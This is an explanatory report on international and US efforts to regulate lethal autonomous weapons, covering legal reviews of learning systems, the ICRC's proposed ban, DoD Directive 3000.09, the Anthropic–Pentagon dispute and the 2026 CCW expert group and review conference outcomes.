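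States have argued about which changes to a weapon should lead to a new legal review. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, covered modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. In September 2026 the British delegate preferred "material", which she said was more familiar in legal reviews, and the group's chair used that word in his next draft. With a neural network, people often can't tell whether a change is material until they have tested the new version thoroughly. It would therefore be sensible to test every update and use the results to decide whether it needs a new legal review.

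On-line learning leaves no time for this. Reviewers could still assess limits that learning can't change. But if the only safeguard against attacking civilians is the part that learns, they would have to approve behaviour the weapon hasn't learned yet.

### The ICRC's proposed ban

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, which it defines as those designed or used so that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". It repeated the call in November 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. In a working paper (2026), it proposes restricting the rest to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. That would exclude a civilian pickup that fighters have borrowed, which is a military target only because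 of how they use it.

How much the ban covers depends heavily on the word "sufficiently" in this definition. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says that users of autonomous weapons in general "likely will not know who or what will be struck". If that alone made a weapon unpredictable, the ban would cover nearly all autonomous weapons, including the guns that protect ships from missiles, and the ICRC doesn't want a ban that broad.

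The "and" is also ambiguous, because it leaves unclear whether failing one of the three tests is enough for a weapon to be banned. A weapon's neural network might recognise warships at sea very reliably although nobody can explain how. The weapon's effects would then be predictable but not fully explained, so the ban would cover it only if failing one test is enough.

Australia's delegate suggested a way to make the standard less vague, telling the expert group that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform the human judgement that the law requires. A lawyer could then ask what the commander had to decide and whether the available information was good enough to decide it. This test has no numerical threshold, but armed forces already apply the proportionality rule without a numerical definition of "excessive".

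Another objection is that the ban would be redundant, since the law already prohibits weapons whose effects can't be limited. Russia's delegate expressed a broader version of this view at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, saying that existing law fully applies and that he saw no convincing arguments for additional preventive restrictions (United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

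The objection is right about the worst cases. But each state now judges its own weapons, usually in secret, and a treaty could replace part of that judgement with a rule that is easier to check. For example, it could ban any weapon whose target recognition keeps learning after activation. This rule would be clear, but it would not cover a weapon with a frozen classifier that nobody had tested properly.

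### Directive 3000.09

American policy doesn't ban unpredictable weapons as a category, but Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a person to approve each strike. In a 2018 paper, the American government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said the right level can differ between weapons and situations.

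The testing requirements are more specific. Testers must show that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adaptive opponents who take countermeasures. Designs must also minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. The directive does not specify a number of trials or an acceptable failure rate, so the officials who approve a weapon have to decide how much evidence is enough.

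US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts some weapons, including supervised ones that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The department set these rules itself and can change them without Congress's approval.

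It is unclear whether the department has already done so. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, wrote in March that the latest update dated from January 2023. The June presidential memorandum required a new one by 3 September.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should also cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. If a program in a command post picks the targets and a simple drone flies to the coordinates, testers would learn little about who will be hit from testing the drone.

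### The dispute with Anthropic

Suppliers can also impose limits. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, an argument that doesn't rule out such weapons in the future. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

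Both sides could accept that the law of war applies and still disagree, because the law doesn't specify how reliable a model must be. A contract can specify this for one company's products, but it doesn't bind a competitor that accepts the department's terms, and it doesn't cover a small flight policy or image classifier that the department develops itself.

### What the expert group adopted

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a set of "elements of an instrument" in a final report, which the UN's disarmament office lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). The elements aren't a treaty, and the group left open whether they should become one.

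The December 2025 draft would have prohibited the use of a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances. This closely follows the existing rule on indiscriminate attacks. The adopted text probably includes this prohibition in some form. Hours before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate listed paragraphs 31 and 32 among those that use the word "must", and the two general prohibitions in the December draft have the same paragraph numbers.

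A later draft went further and required weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Mexico and Peru welcomed this, and Ukraine called the predictability and reliability requirements common sense. Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom wanted to qualify these terms with a word such as "sufficiently". The British delegate added that the terms have no distinct legal meaning, and that "traceable" normally refers to reconstructing how an AI system reached an output, not to finding the person responsible.

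The final text drops all four, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). By the chair's summary, it still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. The chair had explained in an earlier United Nations transcript that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text requires only that it be possible. An army could meet that standard by providing a clear manual, even if nobody read it, although the text also covers risk reduction and accountability.

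The December draft asked states to ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". A clause on mission parameters evidently remained on the last evening, when Türkiye put on record that the clause doesn't rule out autonomous functions within parameters a person has already authorised.

Even the December wording has a gap. Suppose a munition's mission parameters are "attack tanks in this area for 20 minutes", and during the flight its classifier learns to label some tractors as tanks. The target type, area and time limit are unchanged, but some tractors now count as tanks, and the clause doesn't clearly cover that change.

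The December draft said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to comply with international law. It recommended limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time. The adopted text still requires control and human judgement. Human Rights Watch says it narrows their purpose from compliance with all international law to compliance with the law of war alone, while the chair used the slightly wider phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict". Türkiye stated that the references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control.

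Human Rights Watch also reports that the final text removed references to design and development. This matters for learned behaviour because developers choose the reward and the training pictures long before a commander sees the weapon. The loss is only partial, since the near-final text still contained a paragraph on legal reviews.

### The review conference

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with these elements. They gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

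Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations, according to the Associated Press report in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Austria had warned in September that another mandate merely to discuss the issue wouldn't settle anything.

Supporters of a treaty quote figures that measure different things. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted 66 parties to the convention that were ready in August to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. By early September the count was 70, or 55 per cent of the parties, plus six states outside the convention. The ICRC's figure of 163 is the number of states that backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee in October. The resolution called for the negotiation of "an instrument", which need not be a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that most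 of the states calling for a treaty at a UN meeting in May 2025 wanted a strict prohibition on unpredictable weapons.

Press accounts from November agree that Russia and the United States opposed binding rules, but differ on who blocked them. Activists quoted by the Associated Press accused both countries of preventing stronger language, but the same report says advocacy groups complained of obstruction "largely by Russia". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, relaying the Swiss broadcaster RTS, says only that "some delegations" objected to the word "negotiate". The agreed word is "develop" in Yeni Şafak's report and "elaborate" in the Associated Press's, and both may translate the French *élaborer*.

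These accounts support the claim that Russia and the United States resisted a binding mandate, but they do not show exactly how much blame each deserves. Their positions also differ in some ways. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a 2024 General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and the United States did not. In 2021 the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it would work for a new mandate, but that the group should remain a forum for discussion and each state should decide what form human control takes.

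Israel's role in November is harder to establish. Human Rights Watch (2021) held Israel, Russia, the United States and India primarily responsible for preventing negotiations at the previous review conference, and in 2025 it still listed Israel among the states that had repeatedly blocked them. Neither the Associated Press nor Yeni Şafak names Israel or Türkiye in connection with the latest outcome. Türkiye's delegate had said in September that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, and under the consensus rule an objection from Türkiye alone would have been enough to block agreement.

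States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did for antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions. They could then ban unpredictable weapons in whatever terms they liked, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it.
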